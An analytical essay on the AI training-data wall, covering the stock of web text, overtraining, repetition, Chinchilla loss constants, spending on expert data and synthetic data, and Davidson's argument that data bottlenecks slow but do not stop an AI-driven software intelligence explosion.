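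The date when training text runs out is not very sensitive to the size of the stock. Because demand grows exponentially, tripling the stock would delay that date by only 15 months. Growth of the web would delay it even less, by about five months if the web grew 10% a year (the top of the range the team considered) for four years.

The first version of the paper, in 2022, estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would exhaust it by 2024. It assumed that good text came about equally from the web and from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. The estimate rose fivefold after carefully filtered web text turned out to train better models than the curated collections did, and by another factor of 2 to 5 after experiments on training with repeated text. Overall, it grew 30-fold in two years, mainly because researchers learned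 to use more of the text they already had, which is a reason to treat the newer figure as uncertain too.

Reported training sets have grown since, though perhaps more slowly than forecast. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025, some of them synthetic, and Microsoft AI used 30 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1 in 2026. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion would have produced a dataset of about 58 trillion by 2026. A dataset that large may exist unreported, because the developers with the most compute seldom publish the size of their training sets.

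Many site owners now also use their terms of service, or a file of crawler instructions called robots.txt, to keep AI developers out. The estimate of 510 trillion tokens is based on everything Google indexes, whether or not the owner allows training on it. Losing a third of that text would make training text run out less than six months sooner. The effect on quality could be larger if the well-edited sites are the ones that keep developers out.

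Some owners sell access to their text instead. Reddit has licensed its posts to AI developers, though Villalobos and colleagues estimated that it held only about 600 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the estimated 300 trillion tokens of public text. Developers presumably pay for such text because it is high quality or covers subjects that other text doesn't.

An overall total also hides shortages of particular kinds of data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes non-English text, high-quality code, mathematics and medical data as acutely scarce. A developer could run short of any of these long before it runs short of web pages.

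### How overtraining changes the date

The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Overtraining raises the ratio, so a developer uses up the text with less compute. Call the number of tokens per parameter r. Then N = D/r, and C = 6ND becomes

C = 6D²/r

With D at 300 trillion, the stock runs out at the following levels of compute. The last column assumes that frontier pretraining used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 (Mohri and colleagues' estimate, quoted earlier) and that compute keeps growing fourfold a year.

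| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Compute that uses up the stock (FLOP) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | About 2029 |
| 200 | 1.5 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | About 2027 |
| 2,000 | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | Already within reach |

Villalobos and colleagues give 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the compute-optimal case, because their projected stock at the crossing is nearer 400 trillion tokens.

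Developers do use the higher ratios. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion version on nearly 1,900. To estimate how far overtraining might go, Villalobos's team modelled a developer who divides a fixed amount of compute between training a model and serving it to customers. In their model, overtraining was more profitable when customers responded strongly to quality and price. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter under some assumptions and was 100 times higher under others.

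Villalobos et al. calculated that fivefold overtraining would use up the stock of training text by 2027, and hundredfold overtraining by 2025. 2025 has passed, and no developer has published a dataset anywhere near 300 trillion tokens. That fits their observation that developers overtrain their largest models least, because extra training costs the most for those models.

In newer designs such as MAI-Thinking-1, only some of the parameters are active for any one token, and the compute depends on the active ones. MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on about 860 tokens per active parameter. A developer that kept this ratio would use up 300 trillion tokens at about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, barely above the 2026 frontier. Whether the largest models follow similar ratios isn't public.

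### What the loss formula predicts at the wall

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much a developer at the wall would gain by enlarging the model on the same text:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) gives the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With 15 trillion parameters and 300 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.0135 and the data term is 0.0363. Their sum, 0.0498, is the reducible loss, the part that more parameters and data could still remove.

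If compute then grows tenfold and the text can grow with it, parameters and tokens each rise 3.16-fold, and the reducible loss falls 29%, to 0.0354. If the text can't grow, all of the extra compute goes into a larger model, with 150 trillion parameters. The parameter term falls to 0.0062, but the data term doesn't change, so the total falls by only 15%. With these constants, running out of text roughly halves the reduction in loss from the next tenfold increase in compute.

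However, the result depends heavily on the constants, and these have known faults. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data behind the formula from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. It found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published numbers worse. Its values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

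| Compute beyond the wall | 2022 constants: text grows | 2022 constants: text fixed | Refitted constants: text grows | Refitted constants: text fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 29% | 15% | 34% | 30% |
| 100 times | 49% | 21% | 56% | 43% |
| 1,000 times | 64% | 24% | 71% | 49% |
| Without limit | 100% | 27% | 100% | 54% |

The percentages are falls in reducible loss from its level at the wall. With the refitted constants, a developer would hardly notice the wall during the first tenfold increase in compute, because the parameter term is slightly larger than the data term at the wall and a bigger model can still reduce loss substantially. The wall matters more later, because the total gain from enlarging the model on fixed text is limited to what about 80 times more compute would achieve with growing text. Under the 2022 constants, the limit is about 8 times. Villalobos and colleagues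 used the refitted values and likewise found that the gains level off, at the equivalent of up to two orders of magnitude more compute. They estimated that this would sustain slowing progress for another three to six years.

The refitted constants deserve more trust, partly because they agree with the calculation's starting ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives how the best ratio changes with compute when the exponents a and b differ. At 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the 2022 constants imply a ratio of about 260, and the refitted ones about 14. If the 2022 constants were right, developers would want far more text and would run out much sooner.

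Neither set supports a confident forecast at this scale. The models behind the formula had at most about 16 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens. The wall lies at nearly 1,000 times as many parameters and 600 times as many tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula closely matches the runs it was fitted to, but its predictions for larger runs become less accurate as the gap in compute widens.

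Another limitation of the formula is that it adds the two terms, which implies that a shortage of text harms a large model exactly as much as a small one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on fixed amounts of text and found that the shortage harms larger models more. If that holds for much larger models, the predictions in the columns for fixed text are too optimistic.

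### Reading the same text again

The 300 trillion figure relies on repetition being worth a factor of 3 to 5. That range comes mainly from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them on the same text many times over. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

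D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R\* is a fitted constant, about 15, which sets how quickly repeats lose their value. For one trillion different tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens read | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion |
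| 32 | 32 trillion | 14.1 trillion |
| Without limit | Without limit | 16 trillion |

Training a model on the same text four times works almost as well as training it once on four times as much text. In the largest direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens. The benefit of further passes shrinks quickly after about 16.

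Making 16 passes over 100 trillion good tokens would give about 1,000 trillion effective tokens, compared with 300 trillion in the estimate. That would delay the point when training text runs out by a little over a year if datasets kept growing at their historical rate. Villalobos's team capped the benefit at a factor of 5 because making so many passes uses compute inefficiently and developers rarely do it.

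Extra passes over the same text can do harm, because the model starts to memorise that text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The formula leaves this out, since it allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the harm in some runs and expected better training methods to prevent it. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured it directly by comparing each repeated run with a single pass over the same text and with an equally long run on fresh text. Of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass, about a quarter ended up worse.

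They found that a second pass was worth nearly as much as fresh text in every case. For later passes they calculated the point at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

Passes ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

At 20 tokens per parameter, this comes to between five and six passes, and at 200 it comes to nearly ten. Overtraining uses up the stock of text sooner, but an overtrained model can also benefit more from repeated passes over it.

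Earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate more or less repetition of their training text. Chai and Xiong trace the disagreement to what each study held constant. When they gave every model the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the amount of text along with model size, the best number hardly changed on ordinary web text. The fixed-text result applies to a developer that has run out of new text but keeps building larger models.

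Their fitted results include a small-scale data wall. With half a billion unique tokens, the loss was lowest for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes over the data. That takes about 35 times as much compute as a single pass at the Chinchilla ratio. Within the range of sizes they tested, using more compute than that increased the loss.

Repetition also works least well for some of the text in shortest supply. Models trained on code, which is more predictable than prose, deteriorated fastest. After 16 passes, a model trained on code performed much worse than at its peak, while the performance of one trained on books was still steady. Showing a model the same block many times in a row also did far more damage than returning to it once per pass. All of these runs used small models without weight decay, a standard safeguard against memorising, so developers who use it can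 probably repeat text more often.

### Learning more from a fixed amount of text

Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training, which makes it harder for a model to store individual passages. Kim and colleagues tested how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With the usual amount of weight decay, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even when they tuned the number of passes over the data. Weight decay about 30 times the usual amount worked best for the largest models, and with it performance kept improving as models got larger.

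The researchers then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the researchers projected a single model of unlimited size would. They estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result of taking both methods to their limits.

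Other groups have reported further gains in data efficiency. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest to reach the lowest loss by training on 100 million tokens, with no limit on compute. In March 2026 its organisers announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold gain. Xu and colleagues added a training exercise that hid random words in the input. Beyond the gain from strong weight decay, this had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much text.

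If a fivefold gain carried over to the frontier, it would postpone the data wall by about two years. But these experiments used around a millionth of the text that a model at the data wall would use, and they needed a great deal of extra compute to get by with less text. The Slowrun ensemble had 180 parameters per token, 3,600 times the Chinchilla ratio. At the data wall, a single pass through the text at that ratio would take about 10³² FLOP, which training runs would reach around 2035 if their compute grew fourfold a year. Smaller ensembles need much less compute and capture part of the benefit. Kim's team also distilled eight models into one and kept 83% of the improvement, which reduces the compute needed to run the result but not the compute needed to train it.

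The methods may become useful sooner for scarce kinds of text, where a developer already has more compute than data. When Kim and colleagues gave an existing model extra training in mathematics, an ensemble trained on only 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the ordinary way on all 73 billion.

### Has the wall already arrived?

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that pretraining as the field knew it would end. He argued that compute was still growing but data was not, because there is only one internet. He mentioned agents, synthetic data and using more compute when a model answers as possible ways forward.

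Developers have reported substantial gains from pretraining since then. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a co-leader of the project, credited its improvement partly to better pretraining and said he saw no limit ahead. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Google didn't publish measurements that would separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training stages. MAI-Thinking-1, which was pretrained on human-written text, is better documented, although later reinforcement learning also contributed to its results.

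These gains are consistent with Sutskever's point about supply, because a developer can improve pretraining without new text by using better filtering, a better design or more compute. But they are evidence against the idea that pretraining had already stopped producing better models by the end of 2024.

Villalobos and colleagues put the compute of the largest models of early 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which requires 13 trillion training tokens at the Chinchilla ratio. The 2026 estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP requires 41 trillion. That is less than half of the roughly 100 trillion good tokens on the indexed web, so a compute-optimal developer wouldn't yet have had to train on any of it twice.

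## Can money and compute supply the missing data?

The web still holds enough text for a compute-optimal developer, but it has few records of people working through long tasks. The main reply to this objection is that developers can have such data made. A company that can pay for chips can also pay experts to write tasks, or use its chips to generate data. On this view, forecasts based on compute will still be roughly right. Kokotajlo gave an early form of this reply, and Tom Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives another form of it. The report forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing, and it expects synthetic data and multimodal data, such as images and video, to make the shortage surmountable.

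For the reply to work, developers have to be able to afford the data, and further spending has to keep bringing useful data.

### What developers pay for data

Outside data still costs developers much less than compute. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2026 compute budget at about $50 billion, roughly triple the previous year's, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. Shafaq News, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a year. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to figures Epoch AI takes from The Information.

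Suppliers' revenues also indicate how much developers spend on data. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to write tasks for models and mark the answers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, puts its revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, 91% of it from model developers. By June its revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year, and its competitor Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. For Scale AI, an older supplier, the available figure is a valuation of more than $29 billion when Meta invested in 2025, reported in 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). That valuation reflects what investors expected Scale AI to earn and doesn't show what developers were spending.

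| Buyer | Data | Compute | Data relative to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $1B planned | About $17B | 6% |
| Anthropic | Over $1B a year discussed, for RL environments alone | $4.1B on training in 2025 | At least 24% |
| All customers of Mercor and Surge AI, 2026 | About $3B a year | $50B at OpenAI alone | 6% |

The Anthropic percentage is probably too high, because it is the following year's budget divided by training costs that have presumably grown since. The OpenAI plan also conflicts with a forecast described in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, in which the company's cost of acquiring training data falls from $500 million to $200 million a year. Both could be right if the forecast covers licences for existing text but not experts and environments.

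On any of these figures, developers could afford much more data. Ten times OpenAI's 2025 data budget would be a fifth of its 2026 compute budget. But OpenAI doesn't seem to plan a large shift towards data. The Decoder reports projected training costs of $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. If the total starts in 2026, that leaves about $115 billion a year for 2028 to 2030, and $8 billion of data would be 7% of that yearly amount.

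A small share could mean that data is cheap, or that there is little good data to buy. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says developers want three to four times as much expert work as his company can supply. He has a commercial interest in describing expert work as scarce, though McIntyre said much the same about experts in attacking AI systems. If experts are scarce, some of any extra spending will go to higher pay rather than more work. ForkLog cites a forecast that hourly rates for top experts would reach $150 to $250 within 18 months. At the time, only about a tenth of the contractors at one supplier earned more than $120 an hour. A developer that doubles its budget gets no extra hours if the hourly rate also doubles.

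### Compute used to make data

Payments to suppliers leave out the data that developers generate themselves. Transformer reports that most R&D compute goes to producing data and to internal research, and mentions guesses that generating data takes around 20% of compute. The two figures have different origins, and neither is based on measuring data generation.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) extended Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending to two Chinese developers, using documents from their stock-market listings. Final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for synthetic data, experiments, basic research and unreleased models. The method can't separate these uses, so the share spent on synthetic data could be large or small.

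The 20% figure probably comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Dean assigns 20% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 to synthetic data and keeps that share until 2027, when he raises it slightly. He calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast". To show how OpenAI could have used so much compute, he supposes that a large model code-named Orion wrote 5 trillion tokens and that GPT-4o generated another 500 trillion, of which the company kept about one in 16.

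Dean's percentage is a share of all OpenAI's compute, including what it uses to serve customers. As a share of R&D compute alone, it is about 31%. He also attributes only 4% of the total to experiments and 40% to training runs. This split is hard to reconcile with the Epoch AI estimate, even though his training runs include some that don't lead to a release.

If 20% is roughly right, OpenAI will use about $10 billion of compute in 2026 to generate data, several times what it reportedly plans to spend on outside data. Suppliers use compute too. Mercor reports spending three times as much on running models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

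This supports the reply, because a developer that makes most of its data with chips needs mainly chips. But it also changes which compute a forecaster has to track. The formula C ≈ 6ND covers only the final training run, so if a developer moves chips from training to data generation, the model may improve while C falls. A forecast based on the developer's whole compute budget would account for this better than one based on the largest training run.

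### Does more spending bring proportionate gains?

A direct test would be to train the same model with the same compute on datasets that cost $1 million, $10 million and $100 million to produce, then compare the results on kinds of work the datasets hadn't targeted. If every tenfold increase in cost added about the same number of points, money could replace free text for a long time. None of the experiments described so far plots capability against data cost this way. The closest is the RL study by He and colleagues, which varied tasks and environments at fixed compute and compared their prices, but only in very small runs.

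Developers probably know more about the value of the data they buy than they publish. 硅星人Pro reports that model developers have started to calculate the return on this data. They also run ablations, training with and without a supplier's data to see what it adds. Some found the data so disorganised that they blacklisted the supplier. A record of one user's actions costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $420), and a complete recording of a work task can cost around 10,000 yuan. Some sellers reportedly get experts to endorse data that a model wrote. Rising revenue at a data company therefore shows that developers want data, but not that the data improves their models in proportion to its price.

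Whether money can supply the missing data depends a lot on how much more data extra spending buys. Suppose useful data has to double every year, compute spending triples every year, and data now costs 6% as much as compute. If doubling the data quadruples its cost, data will still cost only about 11% as much as compute after two years. If doubling the data multiplies its cost by sixteen, data will cost more than compute by then.

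Part of each year's budget also goes to replacing tasks that have become too easy. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who writes problems for Surge AI, creates ones he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gets an answer from the latest ChatGPT within half an hour.

Nobody knows how much it would cost to collect training data for all kinds of work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to a standard list of 18,797 tasks that American workers do, and found that the benchmarks cover 924 of the tasks, or 5%. Benchmarks aren't training data, and developers may hold private data on many of the other tasks. Still, the low coverage suggests that developers can't currently measure AI performance on most of these tasks.

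Under the loss formula given earlier, larger models can make up for only part of the missing data. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel calculates that to match a compute-optimal model, even an infinitely large one would need about a tenth as much data. With the refitted constants, it would need about a seventh.

### Davidson's case for a slowdown without a stop

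In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 8 September 2026), Davidson gives the most detailed defence of the reply. His subject is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster using a roughly fixed stock of chips.

He concedes that data might significantly delay the start. Developers have plenty of code to train on but few examples of research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Because skills learned through RL still transfer poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job.

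Davidson doesn't expect AI systems to need ever more data once they can do the research. Forecasts of an explosion extend the past trend in software efficiency, and greater efficiency reduces the need for data as well as compute. Researchers need more experiments to keep improving software, but they can reuse the same data. He expects two other problems to slow progress.

The first concerns quality. Developers today improve their data by filtering out weak text, paying experts for demonstrations and building tasks from human-written software. These methods all draw on skill that already exists. To train a model that is better than the best people, developers need data that is better than anything people have produced. AI systems could make it by thinking about a problem at length and training on the result, or by setting themselves problems that are easier to check than to solve. Davidson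 thinks this will work but will be harder than collecting what experts already know.

He calls the second problem the paradigm tax. Models work well with the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. When an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist. A few papers about the new design won't be enough, because current models need far more examples than a person does. AI research systems could match people on old techniques but fall behind them on the ones the systems have just invented. Developers could generate many examples or find better ways for models to learn, but either would take time.

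Davidson expects these problems to be fairly minor, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the explosion. He argues that each handicap applies about equally to every later step, so it can't stop the steps from getting shorter. In his example, the step from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI takes four months, and the step from there to superintelligence takes one. If a handicap makes each step 50% longer, they take six months and 1.5 months.

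### Is the handicap the same at every step?

The table extends his example to four steps, each a quarter as long as the one before, and adds two other kinds of handicap.

| Months per step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 5.3 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 6 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 8.0 |
| Every step takes two months longer | 6 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.06 | 13.3 |
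| The multiplier starts at 1.5 and quadruples each step | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

Davidson's conclusion can still hold if the percentage changes. In this example, the steps keep getting shorter unless the multiplier at least quadruples with each step, which seems unlikely. But if each step would otherwise be only 20% shorter than the last, a multiplier that grows by 25% per step is enough to end the acceleration. His argument is therefore strongest if the explosion would otherwise have been very fast.

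A fixed delay, by contrast, sets a minimum length for each step. If every step needs two months of data collection that can't be sped up, each step is still shorter than the last, but none can take less than two months. Davidson's reasoning applies to requirements that shrink along with the rest of the work, such as the computation needed to write examples of a new technique, but not to waiting for people to record their work or for a long experiment to finish.

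We can check his estimate of the total slowdown against past progress. In Patel and Han's small-model experiment, better data supplied about 66% of the efficiency gain, measured in logarithms. If gains from data came half as fast and other gains continued as before, the same progress would take about 1.5 times as long. It would take twice as long if gains from data slowed to about a quarter of their former rate, and 2.9 times as long if they stopped. So a slowdown of less than double is plausible if the 66% share holds for large models, but it depends on AI systems being fairly good at replacing human data.

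Losing the supply of human data could also change whether progress accelerates. Forecasters use a quantity called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if r is above 1. Davidson accepts that the estimate of r would be too high if part of past algorithmic progress depended on growing compute. The same correction seems to apply if part of it came from human data that can't be used for later progress. Suppose the past record gives an r of 1.2, but a third of that progress came from such data. Without it, r would be 0.8, and each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last. The fall in r would be smaller if AI systems could replace some of the data themselves.

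A footnote in the Forethought essay points out that r could instead rise once AI passed the level of the best people. If data becomes gradually harder to improve as it approaches that level, the past trend already includes that drag, which would stop growing once AI passed the level. Davidson thinks a sudden change is more likely, because constructing new data is a different activity from extracting what people know. But he notes that data in many fields is already close to the human level, and that the handicap is probably small if progress in those fields hasn't slowed.

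The essay gives two accounts of the paradigm tax. Its summary says every new paradigm starts without a body of writing about it, so the handicap recurs at about the same size. The main text says developers face it only once, because a model that learns efficiently can master any new technique from a short description. The second account follows better from the essay's argument, but it means that the handicap grows as research moves away from what people have written about, and disappears after someone finds a much better learning method. The AI systems have to find that method while the handicap is slowing them down. One reader doubted that progress could accelerate before AI learned roughly as efficiently as people do, because a researcher's taste has to keep up with a changing field.

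### Knowledge that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed gave Transformer his objections before Davidson's essay appeared. He argues that designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research projects and running very large computing clusters depend on knowledge that exists only in people's heads. Other data doesn't exist because nobody has run the studies that would produce it. More efficient learning doesn't help with either problem if there are no examples to learn from.

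Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, describing the work aloud and answering an AI's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings before training could begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that they would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He expects the delays to add up to several years. These are mostly fixed delays, which Davidson's argument about equal percentages doesn't cover.

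Davidson answers that AI developers have complete access to the work they want to automate. They can watch where a model fails at research, have experts write demonstrations and test the result the same day. This is a good answer for experiment design and programming. A software explosion also doesn't require AI to make chips, so part of Reed's list concerns a later stage. The answer is weaker for judgements that take months to prove right or wrong, because access to the laboratory doesn't produce the outcome any sooner.

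Patel objects that, because RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce, developers first need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" (step-by-step records of people doing tasks) in every field. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples, marking guides and explanations of their reasoning. Mercor and Surge AI advertise jobs as specific as converting old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.

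He doesn't conclude that data will be unaffordable. Developers can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions, so even very inefficient training can pay for itself when a task is common. This argument supports the reply for much routine office work, but it applies less well to rare tasks and to jobs in which people constantly face new problems.

Davidson would accept much of this as true of current methods. His plan relies on AI researchers first inventing a method that learns as efficiently as a person. He points out that learning methods transfer better than trained models. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. He estimates that 1,000 people per job could record their work for four months, giving an efficient method about 300 years of experience to learn from. Firms may refuse to share such recordings with a company that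 could sell the resulting skills to their competitors. He expects exclusive agreements and competition to overcome most of that resistance, and guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

Patel leaves open whether AI systems that learn inefficiently can make the discovery this plan depends on. If they can, the expert examples he describes are a temporary expense. If they can't, developers will have to keep buying examples for one field after another.

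### Robots

Developers working on robot manipulation, which means handling objects with mechanical arms and hands, can buy the same chips as language-model developers, but they have no large, free source of training data comparable to the web. Much of their data comes from people who operate robots remotely while the machines record every movement. Patel says that developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but that robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks.

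A person reading three or four words a second would need about six billion hours to read the web's roughly 100 trillion good tokens. A few million hours of robot demonstrations is around a thousandth of that. Recording six billion hours would take three million people working full-time for a year. At an assumed $30 an hour, their wages would come to $180 billion, more than three times OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. The comparison is rough, since an hour of robot data includes video and movement and may teach more than an hour of reading, but it shows how much language-model developers gained from text that other people had already written.

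Developers could use compute to simulate demonstrations instead. Sceptics quoted by Transformer say this is circular, because current models won't understand messy physical settings well enough to simulate them accurately until they have trained on data from those settings. Self-driving cars have faced a related limit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that these cars took decades to develop, while AlphaZero mastered chess in hours. Safety and practical constraints restrict how quickly a car can practise on real roads, and buying more chips does little to change that.

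But a shortage of data may not be the basic problem. In Web Directions' *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel says robotics is an algorithms problem and fundamentally not a data or hardware problem. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, so the hardware is capable of much more than its software allows. On this view, a better learning method could make the existing demonstrations sufficient. Until someone finds one, a robotics forecast based only on compute would leave out data, the input developers find hardest to obtain.

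## How would a forecast change if data were a separate input?

A forecaster who includes data has to decide how it combines with compute and software. They can count data as part of effective compute, treat it as a separate multiplier, or treat it as a complement, which is an input whose shortage limits what more compute can achieve. These choices give similar forecasts as long as data keeps improving at its past rate, but very different ones if that rate changes.

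### Three formulas

Most compute-based forecasts leave data inside effective compute, E:

E = C × A

Better data raises the efficiency gain from software, which is counted separately from training compute. A forecaster who extends the past growth of that efficiency gain therefore also extends the past gains from data.

The separate multiplier splits the software gain in two:

E = C × S × Q

Q is the gain from the quality and coverage of data, and S is the gain from all other software. Q excludes the quantity of text because C already includes it (C ≈ 6ND). S times Q equals the old A, so the formula fits the same history, but the forecaster can now assume that Q stops growing while S continues to grow.

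In both formulas, 1% more compute always gives 1% more effective compute, so the elasticity is 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the others stay fixed. The elasticity is unlikely to stay at 1 when data runs short, just as a bakery that doubles its ovens but not its flour won't bake twice as much bread.

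A constant-elasticity production function allows for this:

E = [(1 − s)X^ρ + sZ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- X combines compute with all the software gains that don't come from data.
- Z is data. X and Z both start at 1, on scales chosen so that each grew as fast as effective compute in the past.
- s is data's share of that past growth, measured in logarithms.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) determines how well one input can replace the other.

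The "constant elasticity" in the name is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It is the percentage by which developers raise their ratio of compute to data when data becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. When it is well above 1, compute can largely replace data. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the separate multiplier. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and if data is fixed, adding hardware cannot raise effective compute past a certain ceiling.

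Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* plots such a ceiling for research labour and compute, with ρ at −0.2. If the two have equal weight and one stays fixed, increasing the other cannot multiply output by more than 32. A million-fold increase multiplies output by about 24.

In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) apply the same function to compute and data and set ρ at −0.2, which makes the elasticity of substitution about 0.83. They reason that, under scaling laws, unlimited compute on a fixed dataset still leaves some avoidable error. That supports an elasticity below 1, but they chose −0.2 without estimating it. They also write the scaling law in terms of compute and data, although the usual law uses parameters and data, and compute already depends on the amount of data.

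The usual law gives its own rough estimate of the elasticity of substitution between parameters and tokens, because it is almost a constant-elasticity function of the two. If its two exponents are equal, the substitution parameter ρ is minus that exponent. The refitted Chinchilla exponents are both about 0.36, which gives an elasticity of about 0.74. This is reasonable evidence that a shortage of text limits the return to larger models. There is less evidence on data quality. Subramanyam and colleagues also put quality inside the data term, which makes it a complement to model size, but they tested the formula by adding noise to the data.

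### One forecast under each formula

If compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and takes about 5.6 years to increase a million-fold. The small-model experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* implies that data supplied about 65.5% of the software gain, measured in logarithms. At that share, better data would raise efficiency 2.05-fold a year and other software improvements would raise it 1.46-fold.

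If data is a separate multiplier and its gains stop, growth is 4 × 1.46, or about 5.8-fold a year. The million-fold gain then takes 7.8 years.

In the complement case, software accounts for 44% of past growth in effective compute, and data accounts for 65.5% of software's share, so s is 0.29. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 0.29^(−5), so effective compute can rise at most about 490-fold with today's data and never reaches the million-fold gain. Without data gains, effective compute grows 5.1-fold in the first year and 2.1-fold in the fourth. By the end of the fourth year, 1% more compute adds only about 0.35% to effective compute.

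The table shows how many years the million-fold gain takes. "Half as fast" and "twice as fast" refer to growth in logarithms.

| Gains from data | Inside effective compute | Separate multiplier | Complement, ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the past rate | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Half as fast | 5.6 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Stop | 5.6 | 7.8 | Never |
| Twice as fast | 5.6 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

The first column of results doesn't change because the forecaster has no data term to adjust. That forecast would change only after someone measured slower or faster growth in A.

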